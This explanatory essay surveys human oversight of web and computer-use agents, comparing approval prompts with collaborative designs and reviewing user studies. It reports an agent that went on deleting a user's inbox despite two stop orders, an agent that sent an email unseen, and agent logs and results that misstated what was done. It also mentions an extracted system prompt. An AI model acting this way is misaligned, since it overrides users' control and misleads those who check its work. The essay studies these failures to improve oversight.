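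The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was so large that it filled the model's context window, the limited amount of text the model can work with at once. To make room, OpenClaw compressed the earlier part of the session, a process called compaction. The compressed version left out Yue's instruction but kept the task of clearing the inbox.

Yue twice told the agent to stop, in different words, and it kept going. She could not halt it from her phone and had to run to the computer to shut down its processes. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that other users told her OpenClaw's software recognises a plain "stop". If they were right, an enforced control existed, but it depended on a particular word that someone in a panic might not use.

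Afterwards OpenClaw apologised and saved Yue's request to a memory file as a permanent rule. The file survives compaction, so the rule is harder to lose, but the model still has to read and follow it, and the file cannot itself prevent a deletion. Yan cites the incident as evidence that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. An enforced gate outside the model would hold the delete command until Yue pressed a button, whatever was in the model's context.

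Commercial products use both gates and instructions. Chrome's list of sensitive sites is a gate, since ordinary software checks the address against the list. OpenAI's confirmation policy is closer to Yue's instruction, because it consists of words that the model has learned to follow. Training gives the policy much better support than a line in a chat has, and the perfect scores on financial transactions suggest that this training works well for the clearest cases. The score of 0.94 on general confirmations shows that it can still fail elsewhere.

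Approval steps are most reliable when they withhold something the agent needs. An agent that never receives a password cannot type it into a fake login page, and an agent without a card number cannot enter it at a checkout. This protection is weaker once the user has signed in to a shop that stores the card, because the agent may then only need to press a button to buy something.

Gates also have to cover every route an agent can take to a site. According to Digital Matters' *The ChatGPT Chrome Extension Now Acts on Your Tabs* (2026), organisations can set site rules for ChatGPT's Chrome extension that their staff cannot override, but these rules do not apply when ChatGPT controls the browser through its separate Computer Use feature. An administrator who blocked a payroll site in the extension might wrongly assume that ChatGPT could no longer reach it.

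### Choices that never trigger a prompt

Even a system that reliably asked for approval before every payment would miss many of the decisions that shape the result. In the hotel example, the agent's choice of booking site and its reading of "near the centre" largely decide where the user stays. The user can freely reverse both until the booking goes through, so a system that classifies actions by harm and reversibility has no basis for asking about them.

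*ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) reproduces part of Operator's instructions from a copy obtained by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. Under these instructions, the agent was to ask before the final step of any task with outside effects, but not before putting items in a cart or taking "other intermediate steps".

Even when an agent asks the user about a preference, it may not have to wait for the answer. OpenAI's 2025 agent could in some cases continue without one, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, and so could the later Astra.

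The designers argue that the final prompt also covers the earlier choices. It appears before anything has happened, which OpenAI says gives the user a chance to step in before a mistake takes effect. Someone who dislikes Hotel A can refuse and send the agent back. Google also has the user review the plan at the start, when they can correct a misunderstanding. Stopping at every ambiguity in between would bring back the many prompts that the compromise was meant to avoid. OpenAI treats needless questions as a fault, and its GPT-5.4 system card lists "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among the deceptive behaviours the company tracks.

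This reply works well for mistakes that are visible on the final page, since a user who wanted 14 May will probably notice 14 June. It works much less well for options the agent left out. The payment page shows Hotel A and €414, but not the hotel on the main square that would cost €459 with tax. To refuse the payment because of that omission, the user would have to suspect that a better hotel existed and look for it.

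Designers could narrow the gap without adding a prompt. Before asking the user to approve the €414 payment, the agent could mention that Hotel A is twenty-five minutes from the centre and that a hotel on the main square costs €45 more. The user could then choose between the two hotels at a point where the agent was going to stop anyway. But the agent would first have to recognise that "near" was open to interpretation, and rules based only on the consequences of each click do not require that.

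## The case for working on the task together

Someone who asks for a hotel "near the centre" may not know how near it needs to be until they see some options. A twenty-five-minute walk might be acceptable if it saves €45 but not if it saves €10, and few people decide that before seeing prices. Advocates of shared work therefore want the user involved while the agent searches and compares, as well as when it pays, which is the collaborator's role on the five-level scale. They think a prompt at the checkout comes too late, because the agent has already discarded the other hotels.

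### Preferences that form during the search

*Interaction-Driven Browsing* (Yun and Jang, 2025) bases this view on older research into how people search. People often start with a vague goal and stop at the first option that seems good enough, a habit the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. Until then, they keep choosing between looking for new options (exploring) and comparing and using what they have found (exploiting). An agent that goes straight from request to result makes all these choices itself, including when to stop looking.

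Yun and Jang's framework returns those choices to the user. A language model first asks a few questions about the goal. The agent then carries out one short run of actions, usually on a single site. The run either collects new information from websites (exploration) or compares or summarises what the agent has already collected (exploitation). The model then reports the results and suggests what to do next. The user picks a suggestion or proposes something else, and the process repeats until the user ends it.

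In one example, Alice asks the agent to buy milk. She tells it to look for fat-free milk on Amazon and Walmart, and says that price and delivery speed matter most. The agent finds three products on Amazon, and Alice agrees that it should try Walmart too. Once the list has six products, she asks for a comparison, chooses a $10 litre from Amazon and tells the agent to buy it.

Alice controls the sources and the purchase, but the agent still does much of the synthesis. It groups half a litre for $5, a litre for $10 and two litres for $20 together as the cheapest products, so it must be comparing price per litre, which Alice never mentioned. It then drops the half-litre because it would arrive a day later, though Alice might have preferred to spend $5. But she has seen all six products and can object, whereas with full delegation she would have seen only one carton.

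The framework's two categories don't separate harmless steps from consequential ones, since entering an address and paying both count as exploration because they involve a website. Yun and Jang name "interaction fatigue" as a risk, and in their example Alice answers three questions and gives four more instructions to get a litre of milk. They have not built the system or tested it with users.

### Sharing the plan

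Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft, puts several of these ideas into practice. Its lead agent, the Orchestrator, directs other agents that browse, write code and handle files (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). The Orchestrator also treats the user as a member of the team and can assign steps to them.

Work begins with co-planning. If the request is unclear, the Orchestrator asks a question. It then writes a plan in ordinary language, and the user can edit, add or delete steps, or ask for a different plan. No step runs until the user accepts the plan. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a charger for a Microsoft laptop. The request is clear, and an agent might reasonably plan to search Amazon. But the user may know that only Microsoft's own site officially sells the charger, and can change the plan before the agent opens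 a page.

Once the task is running, the user sees the agent's browser next to its written updates. They can pause the agent, send it a message, or click in the browser themselves and then hand control back. The Orchestrator keeps checking whether the current step is finished and whether the plan still makes sense. If a site is down, for instance, it drafts a new plan and asks the user to approve it. It can also ask the user for help, though it is instructed to try the other agents first.

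Magentic-UI also has approval prompts, called action guards. Developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval and scrolling never does. Clicking a button may be irreversible, so a second model determines whether each click needs the user's approval. A separate list limits the sites the agent may visit without permission.

Cocoa, a system for scientists (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024), lets people divide the plan with the agent more explicitly. A researcher highlights a question in a project document, and the agent proposes several plans. Each step in the chosen plan has a switch that assigns it to the researcher or the agent. For example, researchers might have the agent search for papers, pick out the important ones themselves, and then have the agent look for related work.

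The plan can run one step at a time or continuously, stopping only at steps assigned to the researcher. After each step, the researcher can edit the result, for example by deleting irrelevant papers and adding ones the agent missed, and later steps use the corrected list. If an edit to the plan changes its direction, Cocoa replaces the steps that follow. Cocoa works with an academic database and doesn't operate ordinary websites, so it is evidence more about sharing the work of selecting and synthesizing sources than about sharing control of a website.

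### Sharing the browser

In CowPilot, a Chrome extension from Carnegie Mellon University, the user and agent take turns at the level of single clicks, without a shared plan. The agent highlights the button or field it proposes to use and gives its reason (Huq, Ou and colleagues, *CowPilot*, 2025). The user has up to five seconds to object before the agent goes ahead.

A user who rejects or pauses the step can operate the page directly. The extension records what they do, and a language model turns the clicks and keystrokes into the same kind of action list the agent produces. When the user presses "resume", the agent can see both its own steps and the user's corrections. In one example, the agent opened a list of forums but could not find the one about space. The user opened that forum, and the agent then found the right post and its comments.

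A user who can veto every action the agent suggests still gets little help with larger choices. For example, the agent might suggest clicking on Hotel A, and the user would have five seconds to decide whether it was worth viewing, without seeing which other hotels the agent had passed over.

*Facilitating Proactive and Reactive Guidance for Decision Making on the Web* (Huang and Narechania, 2026) presents WebSeek, a browser extension in which the user and an AI build tables and charts from web pages. The user clicks on a price, title or photo to copy it into a table, and each copied item has a link that reopens the original page and highlights where the item came from.

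When the user has copied two similar items, the AI offers to fill in the next rows, which appear in green until the user accepts them with the Tab key. If the user is idle for more than five seconds, the AI may suggest a larger change, such as merging a table of cameras from Amazon with one from eBay. It lists the steps involved, including converting the prices to one format. Its suggestions disappear if the user starts typing in the same place, and it needs permission to change anything off screen.

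For the Lisbon trip, the user could make a table of hotels with columns for walking time and total price including tax. The table would show Hotel B's €459 alongside Hotel A's €414, and the user could sort by either column. WebSeek's AI can open pages and collect data, but it has no tool for making a purchase, so the user would book the room themselves.

The table compares how these designs divide control. It includes Pista, a spreadsheet agent discussed below.

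| | Actions | Sources | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-UI | Agent acts; user can take over and approves irreversible steps | User can name sites in the plan and restrict the agent to a list | Agent writes the answer; user can question it |
| CowPilot | Agent acts unless the user objects within five seconds | Whoever is navigating, usually the agent | Usually the agent |
| Cocoa | User assigns each step to one or the other | Agent finds papers; user adds and removes them | Whoever has that step |
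| WebSeek | User browses; AI can open pages and collect data | User, with suggestions from the AI | User and AI build tables and charts together |
| Yun and Jang | Agent, in short runs | User decides where to look and when to stop | Agent compares; user chooses |
| Pista | Agent edits one step at a time; user can revise each | The user's own spreadsheet | Agent writes formulas that the user can inspect and change |

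### Does sharing improve the result?

The most striking figures come from CowPilot, which Huq and colleagues tested on 27 tasks from WebArena, a set of imitation websites, with three of the paper's authors as the users. The agent, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed 48% of the tasks alone, people alone completed 89%, and the two together completed 95%. The often-quoted gains of 47% and 6% are therefore percentage points. In relative terms, the success rate together was almost double the agent's and about 7% higher than that of people alone.

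Working together gave a large gain over the agent alone, but the gain over people alone was fewer than two tasks out of 27, and the users knew the tool better than anyone. The agents also date from early 2025 or before. A weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, completed only 4% of the tasks alone. With a person taking nearly half the steps, it completed 81%, which is still fewer than people completed by themselves.

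With GPT-4o, the agent took 84.8% of the steps in shared mode, and the person took about one step per task, compared with about ten for people working alone. These counts greatly understate the attention that sharing requires, because a user with five seconds to object also has to watch the agent's steps. Huq and colleagues counted steps rather than minutes, so their study can't show whether sharing saved time.

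Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. Magentic-UI answered 30.3% correctly by itself and 51.9% with a simulated user, a language model that had extra information about each question. It asked for help on only 10% of the questions, which suggests that a little advice at the right time can greatly improve accuracy.

However, the simulated user's extra information included a human-written solution, which often contained the answer. The researchers instructed it to give only indirect guidance, but it still revealed the answer in 6% of the tasks where Magentic-UI produced a final answer. In the 18% of tasks where Magentic-UI produced none, the simulated user answered instead. Some of the improvement may therefore come from replacing the agent rather than working with it. A second simulated user, with a stronger model but no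 extra information, raised the score to 42.6%.

All these tasks had a correct result fixed in advance. They can show that people correct agents' mistakes, but not that people make better choices when their preferences are still forming. Cocoa's evaluation comes closer to testing this, because Feng and colleagues had 16 researchers work on open questions from their own projects, once with Cocoa and once with a chatbot that used the same agent.

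The researchers who used both systems found Cocoa easier to steer than the chatbot, with median ratings of 4 and 3 out of 5, but ease of use did not differ significantly. With Cocoa, they spent 34% of the session passively reading results, compared with 54% with the chatbot, and spent more of the session changing them. But they rated the two systems equally useful, at 3.5, so greater control over the sources and the plan did not produce results they valued more.

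*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether taking part helps people catch errors. It used Pista, an Excel agent that stops whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps. Pista shows the formula with an explanation. The user can ask a question or correct the step, and Pista then reworks the later steps and keeps the old version for comparison. The team was based mainly at the University of Southern California, with one co-author at Microsoft.

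Sixteen people each did one task with Pista and another with a version that made all its changes at once and then summarised them. Sabouri and colleagues conclude that taking part revealed errors that a later review would have missed, but their measurements support this only weakly. An average session turned up 2.12 problems with Pista and 1.75 with the other version, including problems the tool itself pointed out, and the paper reports no significant difference. The share of subtasks completed was also similar, at 53% with Pista and 50% with the other version. The conclusion relies mostly on participants' accounts. One person, for example, said they would not have thought to check a formatting rule.

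Taking part helped people understand the work. Participants' explanations of what the agent had done contained an average of 4.4 relevant points with Pista and 2.9 without it, a significant difference. Twelve of the 16 felt more ownership of the result. Participants also trusted Pista more, although its results were hardly better, and one said this trust made thorough checking feel less necessary. If that reaction is common, working alongside an agent could lead people to check the final result less carefully.

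The evidence for WebSeek is also mostly about how people felt. Fifteen people used it to check a news story and research a product. Huang and Narechania report that participants finished the tasks, felt confident and in control, and considered direct editing indispensable. The study was exploratory, and participants could feel confident without having chosen the right product.

### Time and better agents

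The main objection to sharing a task with an agent is that it uses up the time the agent is supposed to save. Twelve people tried Magentic-UI on three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and working out whether an annual aquarium pass was worth buying. Eight complained about delays, and only five said they would like to use the system often. Several preferred letting it work in the background, and one said watching it throughout "defeats the whole purpose".

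In a technical test, WebSeek took more than 11 seconds on average to suggest values for table cells, even on easy tasks. A user could have copied another item by hand in that time.

Microsoft Research's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent* acknowledges that editing a plan takes time upfront but argues that it can save much more time later by preventing a wasted run. Magentic-UI's running times make this plausible. On WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites, its successful runs took a median of just under two minutes and its failed runs took almost four. A user who corrected a misunderstanding in the plan could avoid a failed run and a second attempt, though most of the time saved would be the agent's rather than the user's.

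Sharing the task could even make the search longer. Yun and Jang expect that people will raise their standards when an agent does the tedious part, and keep looking where they would once have settled. Users may find a better hotel, but they will not necessarily save time.

If fixing errors is the only reason to share tasks with an agent, the case for sharing weakens further as agents improve. CowPilot's large gain depended on an agent that failed more than half the time. If an agent could complete 95% of the same tasks alone, its user could raise the success rate by at most five percentage points. Current agents are not yet that reliable on harder web tasks.

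Its advocates reply that people also step in for reasons other than errors. Mozannar and colleagues found that some participants took over because Magentic-UI was slow or wrong, which a better model could fix. Others wanted to make a decision themselves or follow up something that interested them. Nine of the 12 expected to use such a system to gather information and then make the final decision themselves. Participants often edited the plan beforehand to include their own preferences, and ten changed it, or tried to, after the agent had started.

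Feng and colleagues saw something similar when seven researchers used Cocoa on their own projects for a week. Early results changed how the participants understood the problem, so they kept the useful steps and redirected the rest. A better model could predict a preference the user has but hasn't mentioned, but it cannot look up one the user hasn't formed yet. For example, the traveller might learn from the first set of reviews that central Lisbon is noisy at night and decide that a quiet street matters more than a short walk.

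This is a good reason to let people see the options and change direction, but it doesn't justify sharing every step. The traveller needs to see the reviews but doesn't need to watch the agent type the dates. In Cocoa's lab study, participants edited only about a third of the plan's steps, and most gave all the steps to the agent, partly out of curiosity and lack of time. They kept more steps for themselves during the week-long study, especially deep reading and decisions about the direction of their research. Scientists may value that work for what it teaches them, while someone who orders the same milk every week has little to discover and would do better with one of Magentic-UI's saved plans.

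A supporter of full delegation could accept much of this and have the agent return with three hotels instead of a booking. But the agent would choose all three based on the original request, so a traveller who now wanted a quiet street might find no suitable hotel on the list and have to send the agent back to search again. This process would be much the same as Yun and Jang's loop, and the two sides would then differ mainly over how often the agent should return before it books.

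## The case for keeping some decisions with people

Some people think that certain choices should stay with the user even if the agent makes no mistakes and understands the request. In the Lisbon example, the traveller would still pick the hotel, because that choice involves personal judgement. On this view, a better agent would return to its user less often because of errors, but it would still return for choices like this one.

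Supporters give several reasons for this, and some of them weaken as agents improve.

### An argument against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, went through 14 values, from accuracy and privacy to sustainability, and considered how the benefits and risks for each change as an agent gains autonomy. All four authors work at Hugging Face, an AI company. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

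1. The more control people hand to an agent, the greater the risks to people.
2. An agent with complete freedom to write and run code may be able to override human control.
3. Full autonomy has no clear benefit to set against these risks, and agents under some human control offer a better balance.
4. Therefore, developers should not build fully autonomous agents.

"Fully autonomous" here means only an agent that can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance, the highest of five levels. One level down, people decide which functions exist, and the agent decides which to use, when and how. A web agent that can only click, type and scroll belongs on that lower level, even if it books a hotel without asking the user anything. The conclusion therefore doesn't rule out delegating a whole booking, although the claim that risk grows as people hand over more control is still a reason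 against it.

That claim depends partly on agents being unreliable. The risks to accuracy, consistency and truthfulness arise because language models make things up or give different answers to similar questions, and errors can build on one another over a long task. Mitchell and colleagues end with a false alarm from 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems. Reliable agents would remove much of this risk, but some other risks would remain. An agent would still need personal information to act for someone, and a thief who broke into its accounts could get all of it at once. Reliability also would not protect the jobs of people whose work agents take over.

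The premise about overriding control is about what an agent can do, so it could be true even of an agent that never makes a mistake. Whether anyone is harmed depends on whether the agent would use that ability against people's wishes or an attacker could make it do so.

The claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit is the one most likely to weaken as agents improve. Mitchell and colleagues accept that greater autonomy lets agents help people in more ways and could save people more time if the agents are accurate. Their argument is a good reason to limit agents that are unreliable or easy to attack, but a weaker reason to ban full autonomy permanently.

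Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, do want a permanent rule. They reject a time limit because they think some of their 12 arguments will always hold. One is that AI systems trained on human data take on human faults such as prejudice and deception, which people have not outgrown over the generations. This argument still depends on AI having defects, and on a prediction that engineers won't remove them. The rule also covers less than the title suggests, because they define fully autonomous AI as a system that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. An agent that books a hotel near the centre at a traveller's request would fall outside that definition, since the traveller set the objective.

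### Browsers without agents

Some browser makers have objections to agents that better performance wouldn't resolve. Vivaldi (2025) argues that browsing should mean exploring, comparing and making up one's own mind, and that built-in assistants turn it into "inactive spectatorship". By that standard, a more accurate agent could be worse, because the user would have even less reason to look at anything. Vivaldi also promised not to use a language model to add a chatbot, a page summariser or a form-filling tool to its browser "until more rigorous ways to do those things are available", a condition that a sufficiently accurate agent might meet.

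Vivaldi's chief executive, Jon von Tetzchner, has said that very few of the people who contact him want a browser with AI built in, according to Slashdot's *Vivaldi Browser Doubles Down On Gen AI Ban*, but people who write to Vivaldi are hardly a typical sample. The company uses AI for translation, but it has kept its position on agents. Rijo (2026) reports in *Vivaldi bets the Big Tech detox begins in the browser* that its new edition for schools, companies and governments has no agents.

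Waterfox, another browser, leaves out language models for privacy reasons. In *Where Waterfox stands on AI and LLMs*, Kontos (2026) objects to sending people's browsing data to third parties and says this position will probably never change. He also criticises users who treat Waterfox as opposed to all AI.

Mozilla lets Firefox users decide whether the browser uses generative AI at all. Since February 2026, Firefox has had a single switch that blocks all current and future generative AI features, and the setting survives updates, according to Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox*. The browser's most integrated AI feature, Smart Window, can compare open tabs and recommend products or plans. Mozilla's *Smart Window Privacy Notice* describes it as entirely opt-in. In September 2026, the company wrote in *Choose the level of AI integration in your browser with Firefox* that there was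 no "one right answer" on how much AI to use. Users who turn on Smart Window still have to judge its recommendations.

THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but it planned a revised version to guide development from 2027. A ranking like this protects the user's power to stop an agent, but it doesn't by itself reserve any particular choice for the user, so an agent could respect every limit and still choose the user's hotel.

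### What people want to hand over

Few people say they want to hand over everything to an AI agent. For *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) surveyed 64 students at Virginia Tech, most of them in computer science. Only 6% preferred full delegation and 5% full manual control. Another 42% were comfortable sharing control, and 33% preferred mostly manual control with occasional help.

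Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, asked a similar question after each of seven trials. Their 56 participants were mostly computing students in Milan. In each trial, participants watched a video of everyday activity and answered a question about the order of events, such as what happened after a person held a blanket. They then read an answer presented as an AI's. Some groups were actually shown the correct answers from the dataset, and others saw some planted errors. Finally, participants rated their trust from 0 to 4 and said whether they would have the AI summarise a similar video.

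Participants used the AI and checked its output in 58.7% of trials, refused its help in 29.1%, and delegated fully in 12.2%. Even when they rated their trust at 3 or 4, they chose to check or refuse 79.3% of the time.

Within that last figure, full delegation rose steeply with the rating, from 18 of 153 trials (12%) at a rating of 3 to 27 of 64 (42%) at the top rating. If better agents earn more top ratings, many more people may be willing to delegate fully. Participants also became more willing over the seven trials, though Chiatti and colleagues can't tell whether this came from learning, growing comfort or tiredness.

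The task resembles one part of browsing, in which a user judges an AI's account of material they can also inspect. It differs greatly from booking a hotel because the AI took no action and participants could easily judge its answer, having already watched the video. Checking a recommendation drawn from 212 hotels could take an evening. Participants were also choosing for a hypothetical task, where promising to check takes no effort. Users of Claude Code can actually check each command, and they accept more than nine in ten prompts.

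In their main study, Pochampally and colleagues had 20 computer science undergraduates use a real agent, OpenClaw, with invented documents and a test email account. After each of five tasks, the students rated their trust in the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting. The table gives the average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Task | Trust | Wish to be asked first |
|---|---|---|
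| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing a draft, and all 20 students objected. One student had told it to send the email once it was written, but still expected to read it first. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, in which the user is unhappy that the agent acted without permission, even if it did the job well.

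The distinction is less clear in the data because the students also rated the email as the least successful task, at 3.70 compared with at least 4.30 for the others, so some of their unhappiness may have been about the email itself. They also all did the tasks in the same order. A version of OpenClaw that showed drafts might have caused no regret.

The internship result complicates the case for reserving personal judgements for people. Choosing an internship is at least as personal as choosing a hotel, yet the students trusted the agent most on this task and had little wish to approve its work beforehand. They could still reject the recommendation. They seemed to care more about who made the final commitment than about who compared the options, which fits the case for approving only consequential steps. But there were only three offers, and the students could have read them all. With 212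 hotels, a user who can reject the recommendation still wouldn't know what the agent had left out, or whether it had favoured certain kinds of hotel.

People who watched a web agent at work were more concerned about this. *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of Apple's study, in which a researcher secretly operated a simulated agent. The 20 participants all worked for a large technology company. One worried that the agent might take them to one product and they would never learn that another existed. Another said that watching the agent scroll would show them that it had looked at only six rentals.

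Participants consistently wanted the agent to ask before it did anything irreversible or contacted another person. But they generally agreed that they wouldn't watch it in full detail, because then using it would save little time. One wanted to hear nothing until the final click. Another expected people to let an agent pay for a pizza without hesitation after it had worked a few times. Familiarity mattered as well as the stakes. One participant wanted to go through registering a bus card step by step because they had never done it before.

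These were small groups of technically skilled people, so the percentages may not hold for the public. Still, their answers varied, which makes it hard to write a fixed list of decisions to reserve for people. Even the same person may want to decide more on an unfamiliar site than on a familiar one.

### What oversight requires

Leaving a decision to someone does little good if they lack the means to make it. Passi and Singh address this problem in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026. They criticise OpenAI's assurance to users of its 2025 agent that "you're always in control", which rested on permission requests and the ability to interrupt or take over. They argue that a person who gives an agent a goal also hands over discretion about how to reach it.

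They name four things that people need for effective oversight:

- **Knowledge** of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail. The traveller would need to know that an agent may read only the first screen of results.
- **Observation** of its steps, assumptions and sources as well as its answer. The traveller would have to see that it opened five hotels out of 212.
- **Control** over how it works, such as a way to name the booking sites or exclude sponsored entries.
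- **Timely intervention**, which here means before the €414 leaves the account.

Intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell when to press it. Passi and Singh found that the makers of the agents they observed concentrated on intervention and sometimes control. They suggest this is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

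The main evidence comes from a biology laboratory that was testing coding agents. The researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, and its answer fell within the accepted range. When they checked the steps, they found that the agent had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The result passed the test, but no biologist should have accepted it. An agent that recommends a good hotel after reading only the sponsored entries would also be right by luck.

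More detail alone wouldn't have helped. Passi and Singh describe another case in which a team of agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. They recommend a few well-chosen cues instead. For example, the laboratory's lead researcher plotted the positions of a fly's left and right legs, which should alternate as it walks, so he could see at a glance if something was wrong. "Opened 5 of 212 hotels" would be a similar cue for the traveller.

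The report concludes that users shouldn't have to oversee agents alone. Builders should make the agent's work easy to inspect and steer, and organisations that deploy agents should provide time, training, authority and independent review of failures. This division suits a laboratory or an office better than a home, because someone booking a holiday has no employer to train them or investigate what went wrong. More of the work then falls to the company that made the agent.

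### Responsibility for an approved action

A traveller who approves the €414 payment for a hotel that turns out to be a poor choice has agreed only to what the prompt showed. If the prompt plainly showed the wrong week and they approved the payment anyway, they share the blame.

But a user's approval doesn't reasonably cover things they had no practical way to know. The traveller's prompt didn't mention the hotel on the main square. The company that designed the agent decided what the prompt would contain, so it bears more of the responsibility for that omission. Similarly, the student who told OpenClaw to send the email could hardly have approved wording they hadn't read.

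The number of prompts also matters, because a company that knows its users accept nearly every request can't fairly treat each click as a considered decision. Passi and Singh warn that users may become "moral crumple zones", people who are blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

A general warning that an agent can make mistakes doesn't help the traveller find the particular mistake in front of them. A company could reply that it gave the warning and that nobody had to use the agent, which has some force, since a person who hires a careless assistant after a warning is partly to blame for the results. Contracts and consumer law determine separately who must pay for the loss, and that may be someone who did nothing wrong.

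### People who would rather not decide

A rule that reserves a decision for people also forces it on those who don't want to make it. For a blind traveller, comparing dozens of hotels through a screen reader may be the hardest part of the booking, and a rule that left this part to them would take away the help they wanted most. Mitchell and colleagues themselves say that well-designed assistive agents could give people more freedom and opportunity. Other travellers may find comparing hotels boring, and user agency includes being able to decide that a choice isn't worth one's time.

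Von Tetzchner answers that people who want AI can easily get it without a browser that has it built in. That works for someone who can install whatever they like, but less well for a pupil or employee whose institution chooses the software. A general ban on agents would leave even fewer alternatives. Mozilla's approach mostly avoids this problem because one person can block AI without limiting anyone else's choices.

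The reply is weaker when a decision affects other people. The professor who receives an email hasn't agreed to let an agent write it, and a sender who is willing to take the risk can't accept it on the professor's behalf. The reply is also weaker if people who delegate for years lose the ability to choose well, since they may be unable to go back to making the decisions themselves.

When a choice mainly affects the user, the case for letting them decide is stronger than the case for requiring them to. An agent booking a trip could ask at the start whether the traveller wants to see the options or have the agent choose. The same person might want to pick the hotel for three nights in Lisbon but not care which one the agent books beside the airport.

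## Do people notice when an agent goes wrong?

A user can correct a plan, refuse a payment or take over the browser only after noticing that something is wrong. People fail at this in three ways. They may never see the mistake, because it is buried in a long trace or on a page the agent skipped. They may see what the agent did and think it normal. Or they may recognise the mistake only after the agent has acted on it. Each failure needs a different remedy. For example, a shorter trace can make a buried step easier to find, but it won't help someone who sees the step and thinks it normal.

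### Mistakes that stay out of sight

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, Microsoft's prototype for sharing tasks with an agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once: the pizza order, tuna recipes and aquarium passes that Mozannar and colleagues also reported on. They had Magentic-UI's usual controls, but one of the nine completed pizza orders, five of the ten recipe lists and ten of the twelve aquarium calculations were wrong.

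The aquarium task asked how much a family of four would save with annual passes if it visited four times a year. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of them got the right figure. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although the aquarium has separate prices for residents. Two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. The final answer is a dollar figure with or without these assumptions, so it doesn't show that the agent made them.

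In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three items in the cart. The cart held only two, so reading the log more carefully would not have revealed the error.

The researchers accepted the agent's default choices as correct unless a participant had asked for something else. Aquarium prices changed from day to day, and of the three participants who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest and one the weekend price. Some of the "errors" in such a task come from choices that users didn't know they had.

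An agent's mistakes are hard to notice partly because there is so much to read. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, went through the logs of 96 web tasks by hand and marked the steps that a person would need in order to check the answer. The agents took about 12 steps per task on average, and only about three were needed for checking. The rest were home pages, scrolling, failed clicks and abandoned searches, and a reader doesn't know in advance which steps to look for. Watching the agent live is also difficult. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports that people supervising an agent on manipulative pages had to divide their attention between its written plan and its actions.

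A step that looks irrelevant can still explain why an agent chose a poor source. Zhang and colleagues left out pages that had blocked the agent because they did not contribute to its answer. But a traveller would want to know if the best booking site for Lisbon had blocked the agent.

### Why a sensible process is persuasive

For their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter summaries of the trace. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation version explained the answer in a paragraph, with links to highlighted screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and then the agent's assumptions.

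Participants looked at finished tasks and decided whether the agent's answer was correct. When it was wrong, they recognized the error 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. They also took the longest with the specification, about nine minutes per wrong answer. Each design had its own three tasks, so the tasks may explain part of the difference.

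People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed "a similar process" themselves. An outline mostly describes the agent's plan, which is usually sensible. Mistakes tend to happen when the agent carries out a step. For example, "Search by date, filter by price, compare reviews, choose the best match" describes a good hotel search, but it also describes one in which the price filter never took effect. A person who sees that the outline matches what they would have done stops checking for mistakes.

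The evidence an agent shows can also mislead people. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the screenshots showed the information the participant would have relied on. The screenshots came from pages the agent had chosen to visit, so they could support its reasoning without revealing that it had missed a better page. Another participant complained that an agent's citations force people to follow the path it took.

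Seeing the agent's process did help when a step was missing. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had never read a review to see whether the reviewer had a child, which the question required. People who had only the specification, a list of requirements, felt lost without the sequence of events. Participants went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. They liked Magentic-UI's original long trace least of the four displays, but those who also ranked the displays by how well they supported checking put it first.

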